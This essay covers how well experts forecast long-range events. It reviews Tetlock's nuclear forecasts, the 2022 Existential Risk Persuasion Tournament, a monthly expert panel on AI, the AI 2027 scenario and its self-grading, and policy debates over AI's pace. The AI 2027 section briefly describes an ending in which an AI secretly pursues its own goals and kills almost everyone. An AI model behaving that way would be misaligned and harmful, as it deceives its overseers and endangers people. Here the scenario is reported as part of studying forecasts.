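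Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the forecasters a reasonable chance by choosing subjects that change slowly, but not so slowly that everyone would get them right. This choice greatly affects the score. If they had added 170 countries that were never going to build a bomb, such as Iceland and Fiji, and everyone had correctly answered zero, the specialists' average error would have fallen to about a ninth of its value with no improvement in their knowledge. The samples were also small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

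Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought on long-range political forecasting. Radical sceptics think it is futile, because tiny events can change the course of history. Moderate meliorists expect some subjects to be predictable and others not to be. The results refute the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but a sceptic can reasonably reply that experts had no advantage on most of the questions, and that the period was fairly calm.

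The forecasts of nuclear war give the sceptic another argument, because a single run of history can't show which forecasters had the better estimate. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at about 5%, and the others put it at about 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had been. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance over the next hundred years, at 40% and 42%.

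### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts of disaster from AI have the same problem, so researchers have looked for shorter-term questions that might show whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

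The experts and superforecasters had incentives to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, compared with about 0.4% for the superforecasters.

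By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that later happened. The first three are AI models' scores on standard tests.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
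| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single surprise doesn't prove that forecasters are badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen now and then. All four together look much worse, but multiplying their probabilities overstates how much. That gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which assumes the outcomes were independent. Better language models improve all four results, so a person who misjudged the general speed of AI would have missed them all, and the table probably shows something closer to one large mistake than to four.

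The same people made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual total was about 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

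Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suit simple methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

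The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-term estimates deserved more trust. It didn't, because people who had forecast 2025 well were no more or less worried about 2100 than people who had forecast 2025 badly.

### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute began collecting monthly forecasts about AI from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement among them. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The great majority of the forecasts were still far more cautious than the warnings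 of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

In spring 2026, the panel considered artificial general intelligence. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts may have repeated their 2022 mistake, even though they had seen how it turned out.

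Survey questions can also easily go wrong, as happened in the panel's first survey. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but a critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. The survey also asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of the world, rather than how likely each scenario was. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 25% for the rapid scenario. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked its staff for revising their report after the criticism.

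### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which tells a single dated story instead of giving probabilities for separate questions. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar forecast in a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who overlooked the date could have mistaken the post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this assessment isn't neutral.

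In the story, AI takes over computer programming early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The plot then splits into two endings. In one, an American company races a Chinese rival and keeps relying on AI that secretly has its own goals and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group of people holds enormous power.

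The authors described the first few months of the story, asked what would plausibly follow, and continued this way to the end. They then discarded the result and started again. They used trends in computing and AI performance, comments from about a hundred people, and around 25 exercises in which players took the parts of governments and companies. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They said the second ending was not a recommendation.

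They also said that their confidence drops after 2026. Through the end of that year, the story mostly extends trends that people could already measure. After that, AI begins to do the research, so a small mistake about how much it helps leads to larger mistakes later. Vinge thought forecasting would fail near this point, but they expected only that errors would grow faster, and continued forecasting past it.

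When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events it describes, but their median dates were somewhat later. Readers can easily take the story for a stronger claim than that. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If 2027 has a 20% chance, all earlier years together have 5%, and the other 75% is spread thinly over later years, then 2027 is the best single guess but is still probably too early.

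Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, but people often find a detailed story more believable. If a story contains 20 events and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole story has only a 12% chance of coming true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability on average, even though relations could also break off without an invasion.

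#### How the authors graded it

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the predictions its scenario *AI 2027* had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides the actual progress on each quantity by the progress in the scenario, so a result of 0.5 means the world moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

This figure depends partly on how the authors combined their results. The LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58% to 66% when each category of prediction counts equally, but an average of 75% and a median of 84% when each prediction does. The authors explained why they preferred the lower figures, but they were grading their own work.

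They also applied the 65% figure to the rest of the story. In the original, the change from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to the middle of 2029. They expected the change to take longer than that unless AI sped up the research, because computing power and research staff probably can't keep growing so fast.

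Some of the shortfall came from misjudging the starting point, which can make a forecast wrong even if it has the trend right. The AI Futures Project admits that it overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. A few months after the story came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

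They have since reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's forecasts slightly again. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that AI companies' revenue was further ahead of the story than when the group did its grading, so a story that overestimates the pace of technology can still underestimate revenue.

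### What to do when forecasts are poor

*AI 2027* admits that it can't really predict how superhuman AI will turn out, but argues that trying is worthwhile, much as armies run war games for conflicts that may never happen. Someone who writes that a company will automate its research in a certain month has to say who approves it, what its rivals do and whether the government notices, and may find that two of their beliefs conflict. This detail also lets other people say exactly where they disagree, and a few years later everyone can see who was right.

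The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this method focuses on the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them, and from the slow process of companies and institutions changing how they work. American factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Wise's results support part of this, since a forecaster who knows that a machine will exist still knows only a little about how it will affect society. The olympiad result doesn't count against their view, because a gold medal isn't evidence of how quickly institutions will adopt AI.

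"AI as Normal Technology" favours policies that work reasonably well whether AI advances quickly or slowly. It calls this approach resilience, and includes in it better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers, and reporting of accidents. The paper opposes restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because the restriction might help if superintelligence is near but would concentrate power and weaken competition if it isn't.

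In an invented example, strict limits on who may build AI are worth +100 if progress is very fast and −60 if it is slow, while resilience is worth +30 and +20 respectively. Resilience is then the better choice unless the chance of very fast progress is above 53%. That is a strong point in its favour, given how much AI forecasters disagree. But if these defences would fail against superhuman AI, and resilience is therefore worth −50 in the fast case, the threshold drops to 35%. A government that chooses a robust policy needs less precise forecasts of when AI will arrive, but it still needs a forecast of whether the policy would work if AI does arrive.

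MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some decisions can't wait for better evidence. They think AI could plausibly compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while parliaments and courts would still work at human speed. At ten times the pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. People could leave some problems to more capable AI later, but by then it would be too late to solve others, because someone might have already seized power or claimed the resources of space. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start preventing extreme concentrations of power and using AI to make better decisions now.

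Their argument holds even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, as long as it is likely enough to justify preparing for it. Narayanan and Kapoor could support some of the same measures for different reasons. In late 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team published an article on their points of agreement, which included more transparency and outside audits of AI companies. The two groups still disagree about expensive or irreversible measures, for which the speed of AI progress matters a great deal.

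### A limit or a bias

Forecasters have not consistently expected too little change, an error they could correct for. Kahn and Wiener expected too much of nearly everything except electronics. The 2022 participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, and *AI 2027* then overestimated progress in AI. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. In the larger collection that Fye et al. studied, forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late.

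A bias within one subject is more plausible, and computing is the best candidate, since both Kay and the Forecasting Research Institute found forecasters too cautious about it. Forecasters could correct such a bias by adjusting their odds. If events they call 10% likely happen 40% of the time, their odds are too low by a factor of six (1 to 9 instead of 2 to 3). Multiplying the odds of olympiad gold by six would have raised the superforecasters' 2.3% to about 12% and the experts' 8.6% to about 36%. Both forecasts would have been much better, though still below 50%. But estimating the right factor requires many independent results, and the four AI results of 2025 mostly reflect one cause. A forecaster who over-corrected after 2022 could easily have predicted faster change than occurred.

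Some of the errors were clearly avoidable. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament were less accurate than very simple methods, so they had the information to do better and didn't use it well. The border questions look more like a real limit on what anyone could predict, because expertise didn't help at all and errors grew more than twice as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Even there, a better method might find a pattern that the specialists of 1997 missed.

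Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that progress in AI could show whether the best human forecasters are near the limit of what anyone can predict about world events. AI systems are now almost as accurate as those forecasters and are improving quickly. If they stop at about the human level, the best people may already be near that limit. If they go well past it, human forecasters have been missing something. Because testing a 25-year forecast takes 25 years, an early answer will have to come from questions that can be settled within months.
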